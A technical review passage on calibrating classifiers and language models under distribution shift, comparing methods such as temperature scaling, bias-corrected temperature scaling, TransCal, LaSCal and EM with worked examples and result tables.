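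The method fails if some kinds of target input never occur in the source, because no weight can make up for missing examples. Very large weights are also a problem, because Park and colleagues' error bound multiplies the error of the second classifier by $(1+U)^4$, where $U$ is the largest possible weight. This factor is 81 if $U$ is 2 and 14,641 if $U$ is 10. To keep the weights small, they train an extra layer that makes source and target inputs hard to tell apart.

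The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in percent on the target, averaged over ten runs. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, SVHN contains photos of house numbers, and the last row is for pictures of office objects.

| Source and target | No correction | Source temperature | Weighted temperature | Weighted, with extra layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS to MNIST | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
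| SVHN to MNIST | 33.9 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 21.6 |
| MNIST to USPS | 21.3 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| MNIST to SVHN | 60.0 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 8.6 |
| Camera photographs to Amazon pictures | 35.1 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 21.3 |

Weighting alone helped a lot in the first row but did worse than ordinary temperature scaling (TS) in two others. In the shift from MNIST to SVHN, most source examples had weights close to zero, so a few examples determined the temperature. The ECE had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across runs.

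*Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020) proposes a variant called TransCal. It minimises a weighted ECE instead of the Brier score and replaces each weight $w$ with $w^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0.5$, for example, a weight of 100 becomes 10. TransCal also adjusts the estimated error for chance variation in the weights.

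Wang and colleagues tested it on networks already trained with unlabelled target data. The next table gives the ECE on the target data, in percent. The last column is for a temperature fitted with target labels.

| Task | No correction | Source temperature | Park and colleagues' method | TransCal | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, average | 26.8 | 16.8 | 19.8 | 13.5 | 6.2 |
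| ImageNet photographs to sketches | 19.7 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| Computer-generated to real images | 30.5 | 29.1 | 30.4 | 16.1 | 7.4 |

TransCal beat the source temperature on all three tasks, but its error was still about twice as high as with target labels. Its choice of $\lambda$ is also weakly justified. TransCal picks the $\lambda$ and the temperature that together give the lowest estimated error, but that $\lambda$ need not give the most accurate estimate. Wang and colleagues reject the Brier score because it mixes calibration with refinement, but this matters little here because changing the temperature doesn't change the refinement error.

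The same weights could be used to fit BCTS. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) tests weighted Platt scaling, the two-class form of BCTS. With exact weights on partly synthetic data, weighted Platt scaling had an ECE between 0.017 and 0.042, compared with 0.005 to 0.030 for weighted TS.

### Weighting by class

Under label shift, one weight per class is enough. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, use these weights to estimate the calibration error on unlabelled target data. With $K$ classes and $m$ target inputs, their estimator is

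$$\frac{1}{K\,m}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(\hat r_{jk}-p_{jk}\bigr)^2, \qquad \hat r_{jk}=\hat w_k\,\frac{s_{jk}}{t_{jk}}$$

Here $p_{jk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for target input $j$, and $\hat w_k$ is the estimated importance weight of the class. $s_{jk}$ is the fraction of source examples that belong to class $k$ and whose predicted probability for that class falls in the same bin as $p_{jk}$. $t_{jk}$ is the fraction of target inputs other than $j$ whose predicted probability for class $k$ falls in that bin. The ratio $\hat r_{jk}$ therefore estimates the fraction of target inputs in the bin that belong to class $k$.

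In the label shift column of the first table, the weight for A is 2. Among source examples, 35% are A and have a predicted probability of 0.7. That prediction occurs for 75% of target inputs, so the estimated frequency of A among them is 2 × 0.35/0.75 = 0.93. For the prediction 0.1, the estimate is 2 × 0.05/0.25 = 0.40. Both estimates are correct, and they give a squared calibration error of 0.063.

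LaSCal then chooses the temperature that minimises the estimated error. In this example, the best temperature is about 1/3, which changes the predictions to 0.93 and 0.001. The second is now much further from 0.40 than before, and the squared error falls only to 0.040. The Bayes correction described earlier would give 0.93 and 0.40 exactly because, unlike a temperature, it can favour one class over another.

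Popordanoska and colleagues mostly tested LaSCal on target data in which all classes were equally common. The table gives the average squared classwise error over four networks, summed over the classes and multiplied by 100. The CIFAR networks were trained on data in which the most common class had ten times as many images as the rarest.

| Dataset | No correction | Source temperature | TransCal | EM with BCTS | LaSCal |
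|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.62 | 4.88 | 6.53 | 4.39 | 4.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.47 | 28.54 | 56.37 | 26.43 | 5.87 |
| Amazon reviews | 19.19 | 6.10 | 10.25 | 3.05 | 3.38 |
| Wildlife photographs | 19.36 | 17.33 | 14.67 | 19.31 | 14.71 |

Expectation maximisation (EM) with BCTS was slightly better than LaSCal on two datasets and clearly worse on the other two. TransCal, which assumes covariate shift, was worse than the source temperature on three of the four.

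The large gain on CIFAR-100 may be misleading. LaSCal's temperatures there were much higher than the other methods', which Popordanoska and colleagues attribute to the optimisation. A very high temperature gives each of the 100 classes a probability of about 1%, which is also its frequency in the target data. With 15 equally filled bins, the error of such nearly uniform predictions is at most 14 on this measure, half the error with the source temperature. Yet these predictions would be almost useless as probabilities.

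The estimator also needs a lot of data. On tissue images, it overestimated the error with 1,000 source and 1,000 target examples and became accurate at about 4,000. Its accuracy also depends on the weights. An earlier version of the paper, *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023), compares four ways of estimating them on a network trained on CIFAR-100 with uneven classes. RLLS, the regularised method based on the confusion matrix, worked better than EM with BCTS, which agrees with Sipka and colleagues' finding that EM with BCTS is unreliable after such training.

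With two classes and good weights, recalibration can work very well. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) describes a simulation in which one class's share of the data rises from 50% to 80%. Binned recalibration left the model nearly perfectly calibrated, and estimated weights worked almost as well as the true ones.

### Varied source data and guessed labels

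Another approach is to add variation to the source data before fitting the correction. In 2021, Tomani and colleagues proposed adding noise of different strengths to the calibration images, which keep their original labels.

A single temperature then has to be a compromise. In the earlier example of noisier inputs, predictions made with 0.90 confidence were right 90% of the time on clean data and 81% of the time on noisy data. A temperature of 1.2 would lower that confidence to 0.86, which is 4 points too low for clean inputs and 5 points too high for noisy ones.

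*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) avoids this compromise by using several source domains, such as images from different hospitals. It fits a temperature for each domain and learns to predict that temperature from the network's internal features. The method can then predict a temperature for a new hospital, provided that the new hospital differs from the known ones in the same ways that they differ from each other.

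PseudoCal, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2023, fits a temperature using the target inputs and labels predicted by the network. It blends pairs of target images and labels each blend with the class predicted for the image that contributes more. The network misclassifies some of the blends, which keeps the temperature above zero. If the temperature were fitted to the original images and their predicted labels, every prediction would count as correct and the temperature would approach zero. PseudoCal's temperature is useful only if the network's errors on blends resemble its errors on real target images. If the network misclassifies one class as another with high confidence throughout the target data, the predicted labels contain the same mistake.

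### A temperature that depends on the input

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, adjust the temperature for each object that a self-driving car's detector finds. They first estimate how common the object's internal features are in the training data. Let $u$ be the logarithm of this density, measured in standard deviations from its average on the calibration set. The temperature is then

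$$T(u) = T\,\bigl(1+\gamma\tanh(s\,u)\bigr),$$

where $\gamma$ limits the size of the adjustment and $s$ controls how quickly it grows. They fit $T$ and $s$ on source data. For example, with $T = 1.5$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $s = -0.5$, an object with $u = -2$ gets a temperature of 2.07. No temperature can exceed 2.25, however unfamiliar the object is.

They also applied the adjustment to Platt scaling. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between confidence and precision (the share of detections that match a real object). The first two columns of results are averages over simulated corruptions, such as snow. For the last column, the researchers trained and calibrated the detector on data from Boston and tested it on data from Singapore. They fitted every correction separately for each class.

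| Correction | Corrupted camera images | Corrupted laser scans | Boston to Singapore, camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 22.5 | 10.1 |
| TS | 10.3 | 13.4 | 8.5 |
| TS with density | 9.7 | 13.0 | 8.0 |
| Platt scaling | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Platt scaling with density | 7.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 |

The density adjustment helped in every case, but only by 0.2 to 0.6 points. The additive term that distinguishes Platt scaling from TS reduced the error by 2.2 to 6.3 points, even though it was fitted on source data. This is some evidence that class biases can remain useful when the inputs change. But a detector scores each class separately instead of using a softmax, so BCTS might not benefit as much.

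### Calibration, class frequencies and accuracy

Recalibrating without labels is closely related to estimating the class frequencies in the target data and predicting the classifier's accuracy there. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves for two classes that a perfect solution to any one of these three problems gives a perfect solution to the other two.

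The label shift column of the first table can illustrate the proof. Of 100 target inputs, 75 have a true probability of 0.93 for A, and the other 25 have a true probability of 0.40.

- **From calibration to class frequencies:** Average the calibrated probabilities. The result is 0.75 × 0.93 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.80, the share of A.
- **From class frequencies to calibration:** Group the inputs that have the same score and estimate the share of A in each group. These shares, 0.93 and 0.40, are the calibrated probabilities.
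- **From calibration to accuracy:** Calibrate the inputs labelled A and those labelled B separately. On average, 93% of the first group and 60% of the second are right, so the accuracy is 0.75 × 0.93 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.85.
- **From accuracy to class frequencies:** Find the accuracy for each predicted label. If 93% of the inputs labelled A and 60% of those labelled B are right, the share of A is 0.75 × 0.93 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.80.

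The proof suggests that methods for one of the three problems could help with another. It does not solve any of them perfectly, so an assumption is still needed.

Moreo tested this idea with 100 target samples of 250 examples for each combination of classifier and data. For label shift, he used ten tabular datasets and four kinds of classifier. The table gives the average rank of some of the 16 methods by calibration error, where lower is better:

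| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| EM with BCTS | 5.48 |
| EM | 5.71 |
| DMCal | 5.77 |
| LaSCal | 7.11 |
| Park and colleagues' method | 7.31 |
| TransCal | 8.80 |
| Platt scaling on source data | 9.75 |

DMCal is a new method that Moreo derived from class frequency estimation. It finds the mix of the two classes whose scores best match the target scores, then calculates the share of positives in each bin of that mix.

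EM with BCTS did best overall, but not with every classifier. On a yeast dataset, naive Bayes, a simple method that often gives extreme probabilities, had a squared ECE (multiplied by 100) of 35.1 after EM, with or without BCTS, compared with 11.4 after LaSCal. Calibrating with LaSCal before EM usually made EM worse, probably because EM needs probabilities that are calibrated on the source data, not the target data.

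The methods that estimate class frequencies separately in each bin did much worse under label shift, with ranks of about 9. This may be because Moreo trained the estimators on the full range of scores. Inputs from a single bin are not typical of their class, so the label shift assumption does not hold between the training data and the bin.

Moreo tested covariate shift by gradually replacing reviews from one website with reviews from another, using three language models as classifiers. None of the four existing recalibration methods had a better average rank than Platt scaling on source data. Adapted methods did best, especially one that predicts accuracy from changes in average confidence. Methods based on EM did poorly, and applying TransCal before EM led to very large errors.

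However, TransCal was the best method for estimating class frequencies under covariate shift and the worst under label shift. It may have done well under covariate shift because all the review datasets had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so any method that pushes every probability towards 0.5 would do well on them. Moreo concludes that users need to be confident about the type of shift before choosing a method.

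### How many target labels would be enough?

The simplest alternative is to label a random sample of target examples and refit the temperature. None of these studies measures how many labels this takes, but a rough estimate follows from the earlier approximation that each fitted parameter adds $1/(2n)$ to the expected negative log-likelihood (NLL).

In the example of noisier inputs, the best temperature rises from 1 to 1.5. If the logit differences have means of 2 and −2 in the two classes, keeping the old temperature raises the NLL by about 0.025 compared with using the best one. Refitting on 20 labelled examples would add about as much error as it removed. With 100 examples, the NLL would be about 0.005 above its minimum, and the fitted temperature would typically be within 0.3 of the best one. If the shift were smaller, refitting would need more labels to improve on the old temperature.

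Refitting all of BCTS takes more labels than refitting only the temperature. With ten classes, refitting the nine free biases would add about 0.045 to the NLL with 100 labels and about 0.009 with 500. A user with few labels could keep the source biases and refit only the temperature. If label shift is plausible, EM can update the biases without labels.

Han and colleagues give a more formal result for prediction sets, which need a separate threshold for each class. To be 90% confident that the sets include the true class 90% of the time for every class, their method needs at least 51 labels per class with ten classes and 73 per class with 100. If a class has fewer labels, the method must include it in every set. Halving the error of the thresholds takes about four times as many labels. TS may need fewer labels than these figures, because fitting one temperature is easier than setting a threshold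 for every class.

Even a small labelled sample can test the assumption behind a label-free method. In the first example, about 25 of 100 randomly chosen target cases would have a negative test result. Under covariate shift, two or three of those 25 should belong to A, compared with about ten under label shift.

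## Do these methods carry over to language models?

Temperature scaling (TS) and bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS) can correct any language model that chooses from a fixed list of answers. Class biases are especially relevant because prompted models tend to favour some answers whatever the input. BCTS has substantially reduced calibration error when fitted on labelled examples from the same task. Corrections fitted on one task are much less reliable on another.

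### Turning a language model into a classifier

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. To use it as a classifier, one writes a prompt that contains instructions and the input, and chooses a name for each class. If $s_k$ is the model's probability of continuing the prompt with the name of class $k$, the class probabilities are

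$$p_k = \frac{s_k}{\sum_j s_j}$$

Suppose the prompt asks whether a film review is positive or negative, and the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.12 and "Negative" 0.04. The remaining 0.84 is spread over other words and is ignored, so the two probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, giving 0.75 and 0.25. If a class name has several tokens, its score is the product of their probabilities, which tends to give long names lower scores. Some studies avoid this by assigning each option a letter and scoring the letters. The logarithms of the scores serve as logits, so the formulas for TS and BCTS apply unchanged.

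Free text is a different problem because it has no fixed list of classes. "Paris" and "It is Paris" are different texts with the same meaning, so one must first group answers by meaning, as *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) does. These groups differ from question to question, so BCTS has no fixed classes for its biases to correct.

### Label bias in prompted models

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) studied GPT-3, a 2020 language model, with prompts that included a few worked examples. On film reviews, changing only the order of four examples could raise a small version's accuracy from 54% to 93%.

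The model favoured answers that were frequent in the prompt or close to its end. When the prompt had three positive examples followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative. It also favoured common words. On a dataset with 14 equally common topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

These preferences typically shifted the model's probabilities in one direction. For one prompt, the best threshold for predicting "Positive" was 0.68 instead of 0.5, and it gave an accuracy of 94%. In BCTS, this threshold corresponds to $T = 1$ and a bias of $-\ln(0.68/0.32)$, or −0.75, for "Positive". TS could not have had this effect because it never changes the predicted class.

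### Correcting the class terms without labels

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, replaces the input with a text that carries no information, such as "N/A". If the model still prefers one class, they treat the preference as bias and divide it out. With $p_k^{\text{cf}}$ for the probability of class $k$ on this content-free input, the correction in the notation of BCTS is

$$T = 1, \qquad b_k = -\ln p_k^{\text{cf}}$$

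In one example, the model gave "Positive" a probability of 0.618 for the input "N/A". Correcting for this lowers a review's probability of "Positive" from 0.60 to 0.48, so the review is classified as negative. The published formula applies a softmax to the ratios $p_k/p_k^{\text{cf}}$ instead of rescaling them. This gives the same predicted class but different probabilities.

With no worked examples in the prompt, contextual calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at classifying news by topic from 43.9% to 73.9%. On a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence implies another, accuracy stayed at 57.8%. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy and note that their goal differs from matching confidence to accuracy.

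The method assumes that an unbiased model would give every class the same probability when the input has no content. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives a counterexample from a task of judging whether one text implies another. If "N/A" replaces both texts, they are identical, so "entailment" is a reasonable answer to favour. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) instead uses random words from the task's own texts, but *Batch Calibration* reports a task where this also failed.

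Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, estimate the bias from real, unlabelled inputs. Let $\bar p_k$ be the average predicted probability of class $k$ on these inputs and $\pi'_k$ its expected frequency. The correction is then

$$T = 1, \qquad b_k = \ln \pi'_k - \ln \bar p_k$$

If nothing is known about the class frequencies, the method assumes they are equal. Contextual calibration is the special case with equal frequencies and only content-free inputs.

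After a single pass, the corrected probabilities do not quite average to the intended value. In the A/B example from the discussion of calibration error, the average prediction for A is 0.5 and the true frequency is 0.4. One pass changes the probabilities of A from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.73 and 0.14, which average 0.44. Repeating the adjustment until the average is 0.4 gives 0.68 and 0.12. BCTS gives the correct values, 0.70 and 0.10, because it also fits the temperature, but it needs labels.

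Estienne and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, using four datasets. The method lowered the error rate on three of them with as few as ten unlabelled texts. Knowing the class frequencies helped when they were uneven. With 600 labelled texts, BCTS, which fits a temperature and class biases together, was consistently better, especially by log loss. With only 40 labelled texts, some classes were missing from the calibration set, and the log loss became infinite on the dataset with 14 classes.

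### How post-training changes calibration

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text and then post-train it to follow instructions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after post-training on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each. They also tested the post-trained models with the chat template, the format that marks the user's and the model's turns. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE):

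| Model | Pretrained | Post-trained | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised the ECE by 13.1 points, and the chat template raised the ECE by another 2.7. With the template, Gemma 3 4B had an ECE about equal to its error rate of 42%, as expected of a model that is almost fully confident in every answer. According to the published description, the ECE covers all four options, but the values look like those for the chosen answer alone. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares three versions of one model and also reports that post-training can break calibration.

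The format of a question also affects a model's confidence. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models whether a given answer was correct, the average confidence was 15.8 points higher if the answer appeared in the model's own turn instead of the user's. A temperature fitted with one prompt format may therefore be wrong for another.

If post-training multiplied all of a model's logits by the same number, a single temperature would reverse the change exactly. If it also shifted the logits toward particular answers, class biases would be needed too. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) proposes fitting the calibration parameters jointly with the model's adaptation to a task instead of adding a fixed correction afterwards. None of these studies fits a temperature to the same model before and after post-training, so the best available evidence comes from tests of TS on already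 post-trained models.

### Typed decision models

Typed decision models return a probability for each option the caller supplies, rather than generating text. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem) tests three of them. Jev is a commercial model that its vendor describes as calibrated. Tev1-4B and Nimble-9B are open models built on two general chat models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. The paper also tests both Qwen models and two classifiers trained on each task's labels.

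They used five datasets:

- **CLINC150 and HWU64:** requests to digital assistants, with 150 and 64 possible intents. The models chose among 18 to 22 options that always included the right one.
- **FPB:** financial news with positive, neutral or negative sentiment.
- **HateXplain:** social media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal.
- **TREC-6:** questions sorted by the type of answer they ask for, with six classes.

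To simulate label shift, they drew new class frequencies at random around the training frequencies and resampled the test data to match.

Of the 35 statistical tests fixed before the final runs, 14 were significant after a correction for multiple testing. Twenty of the tests compared the open decision models with the Qwen models they were built on. Nimble-9B had a lower ECE than its Qwen model on both intent datasets, by 1.2 and 4.2 points. On financial news, its ECE was 9.6 points higher and its macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all classes equally, was 12 points lower. Tev1-4B gained 10 points of macro-F1 on financial news, but the gain disappeared with more ordinary prompts. Training a model to make decisions therefore does not reliably improve its calibration.

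Ten tests compared Jev under shift with DeBERTa, a smaller language model trained on the task's labels. Jev's ECE rose significantly more than DeBERTa's only on financial news, where the difference was 1.7 points with the 50 sets of class frequencies chosen in advance but averaged only 0.4 points over 2,000 random sets. Jev's main problem was that it was already miscalibrated without shift, with an ECE of 0.279 on HateXplain.

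The last five tests measured whether expectation maximisation (EM) without labels lowers Jev's ECE under shift. EM lowered it significantly on the two datasets where Jev was worst calibrated, by 2.7 points on financial news and 1.8 on HateXplain. Over the 2,000 random sets, the reductions averaged 1.7 and 2.0 points, respectively.

The next table compares EM with the other corrections by Jev's average ECE over 200 shifted test sets. The comparisons with TS and BCTS were not among the 35 tests. The last column uses the true target frequencies, which a user would not know.

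| Dataset | No correction | TS | EM | BCTS and EM | True frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| HWU64 | 0.044 | 0.036 | 0.044 | 0.026 | 0.037 |
| FPB | 0.107 | 0.054 | 0.089 | 0.038 | 0.063 |
| HateXplain | 0.271 | 0.100 | 0.254 | 0.071 | 0.183 |
| TREC-6 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.037 | 0.046 |

BCTS with EM did better than using the true frequencies on the last four datasets because it also corrects errors from before the shift. On financial news and HateXplain, it had the lowest ECE for 13 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers did not test BCTS without EM, so it is unclear how much of its advantage over TS comes from the class biases. But EM alone achieved little, so most of the total improvement must come from fitting on labelled data.

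For the two post-trained Qwen models, a single temperature corrected much of the overconfidence but left a substantial error. TS removed between about half and 72% of their ECE on financial news and HateXplain. For Qwen3.5-9B on HateXplain, the ECE fell from 0.331 to 0.093 with TS and to 0.058 with BCTS and EM.

BCTS with EM was not always the best choice. For Nimble-9B on CLINC150, it raised the ECE from 0.011 to 0.017, while TS lowered it to 0.009. The calibration set had only about 20 examples for each of the 150 classes, which may be too few to estimate the biases reliably. Jev returns probabilities rounded to two decimals, and on up to 7% of test examples it gave the right answer a probability of zero. Neither EM nor the class biases can raise a probability of zero, so the zeros have to be replaced first.

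A user with enough labels for BCTS could also train a model on them. After training on 100 labels, Qwen3.5-4B had a macro-F1 8.5 points higher than Jev's on financial news and 7.0 points higher on HateXplain. On CLINC150, training on 2,500 labels gave at most a marginal advantage.

The experiment favours these corrections because label shift holds by design and the right answer is always among the options. When a separate program chose the group of options for the intent datasets, it left out the right answer in 6% to 7% of cases. The language models still had an average confidence of 70% to 84% in those cases, and no correction to the probabilities of the listed options could make their answers right.

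### Why does the implicit prior carry no guarantee?

EM needs the source class frequencies, but a prompted model has no training set for the task. Iqbal and colleagues therefore use the implicit prior, which is the model's average prediction on unlabelled source examples. For Jev on financial news, the implicit prior for the neutral class was 41%, although 59.5% of the examples were neutral.

Despite this difference, the implicit prior worked better than the true source frequencies. Starting EM from the true frequencies raised Jev's ECE on financial news from 0.107 to 0.172, while starting from the implicit prior lowered it to 0.089. As with the retinopathy classifier, this is because EM treats the model's existing bias as a change in the data when it starts from the true frequencies.

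As the A/B classifier showed, using the average prediction keeps EM from finding a shift where there is none, but EM can still misestimate a real shift if the individual probabilities are wrong. Iqbal and colleagues therefore treat EM with the implicit prior as a correction to test, not as a reliable estimate of the new frequencies.

Contextual calibration was a poor substitute in the same study. On financial news and HateXplain, it lowered the macro-F1 of all five prompted models by 7.6 to 27 points and raised their ECE under shift. Jev's ECE on financial news rose from 0.107 to 0.472. Jev had assigned almost all its probability to one option for the content-free inputs, so the correction drastically changed its predictions. On HWU64 and TREC-6, contextual calibration lowered the ECE of some models.

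### Reusing a correction on another task

Developers often use one language model as a judge to estimate the probability that another model's answer is correct. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a correction fitted on one kind of task, such as mathematics, works on another, such as summarisation. They used 13 judges and eight tasks with 40 questions each. The judges wrote out their confidence as a number, so the probabilities did not come from logits.

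The main experiment covers eight small judges and 448 combinations of judge, source task and target task. The table shows the average change in Brier score on the target task (negative is better) and the share of cases where the correction worsened the score. Platt scaling is the two-class form of BCTS.

| Correction | Change in Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|
| TS, one source task | −0.147 | 13% |
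| TS, all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling, one source task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, weighted by input | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, then EM | +0.023 | 49% |
| TS, 16 target labels | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling, 16 target labels | −0.136 | 12% |

TS with target labels lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, counting only the probability that the answer is correct. This is only slightly better than always answering 0.5, which would score 0.25. Most of the improvement could therefore come from pushing extreme confidences towards 0.5, which does not make the judges much more informative.

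Platt scaling transferred less well, partly because its bias reflects the share of correct answers in the source task. The researchers fitted it on only 24 examples per task, and in a fifth of these fits the slope fell almost to zero, so the correction output nearly the same probability whatever the judge's confidence. For four stronger judges, Platt scaling fitted on another task made the Brier score worse by an average of 0.018, while fitting it on 16 labels from the target task improved the score by 0.118.

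EM lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214 when Afrin and Shihab simulated label shift. It made results worse on the real transfers, where changing tasks alters more than the share of correct answers. It also had only 16 unlabelled scores from which to estimate that share. Weighting by input had almost no effect because no source example resembled the target texts.

The researchers also asked whether a failed transfer can be detected from the accuracy gap, which is the difference in accuracy between the source and target tasks. Suppose 70% of the source answers are correct and the corrected probabilities average 0.70. On the target task, 40% of the answers are correct and the probabilities average 0.60. The calibration error on the target must then be at least 0.20, because the average probability exceeds the accuracy by that much.

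By contrast, the gap can be small even when the judge's probabilities are badly wrong. Suppose a judge is calibrated on the source and, in both tasks, outputs 0.25 for half of the answers and 0.75 for the other half. If 75% of the first half and 25% of the second are correct in the target, then half of all answers are correct, as in the source. The gap is zero, but every probability in the target is wrong by 0.5.

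Afrin and Shihab turned the lower bound into a test that rejects a correction only when its error is almost certainly too high. The test subtracts a margin for chance. With 16 labels from each task, this margin is about 2.7, and since the accuracy gap cannot exceed 1, the test could never reject anything. With 1,024 labels per task, the margin is still about 0.33, and the test detected only 13% of the corrections whose error exceeded 0.10. Fitting a new temperature to 16 target labels was far more useful.
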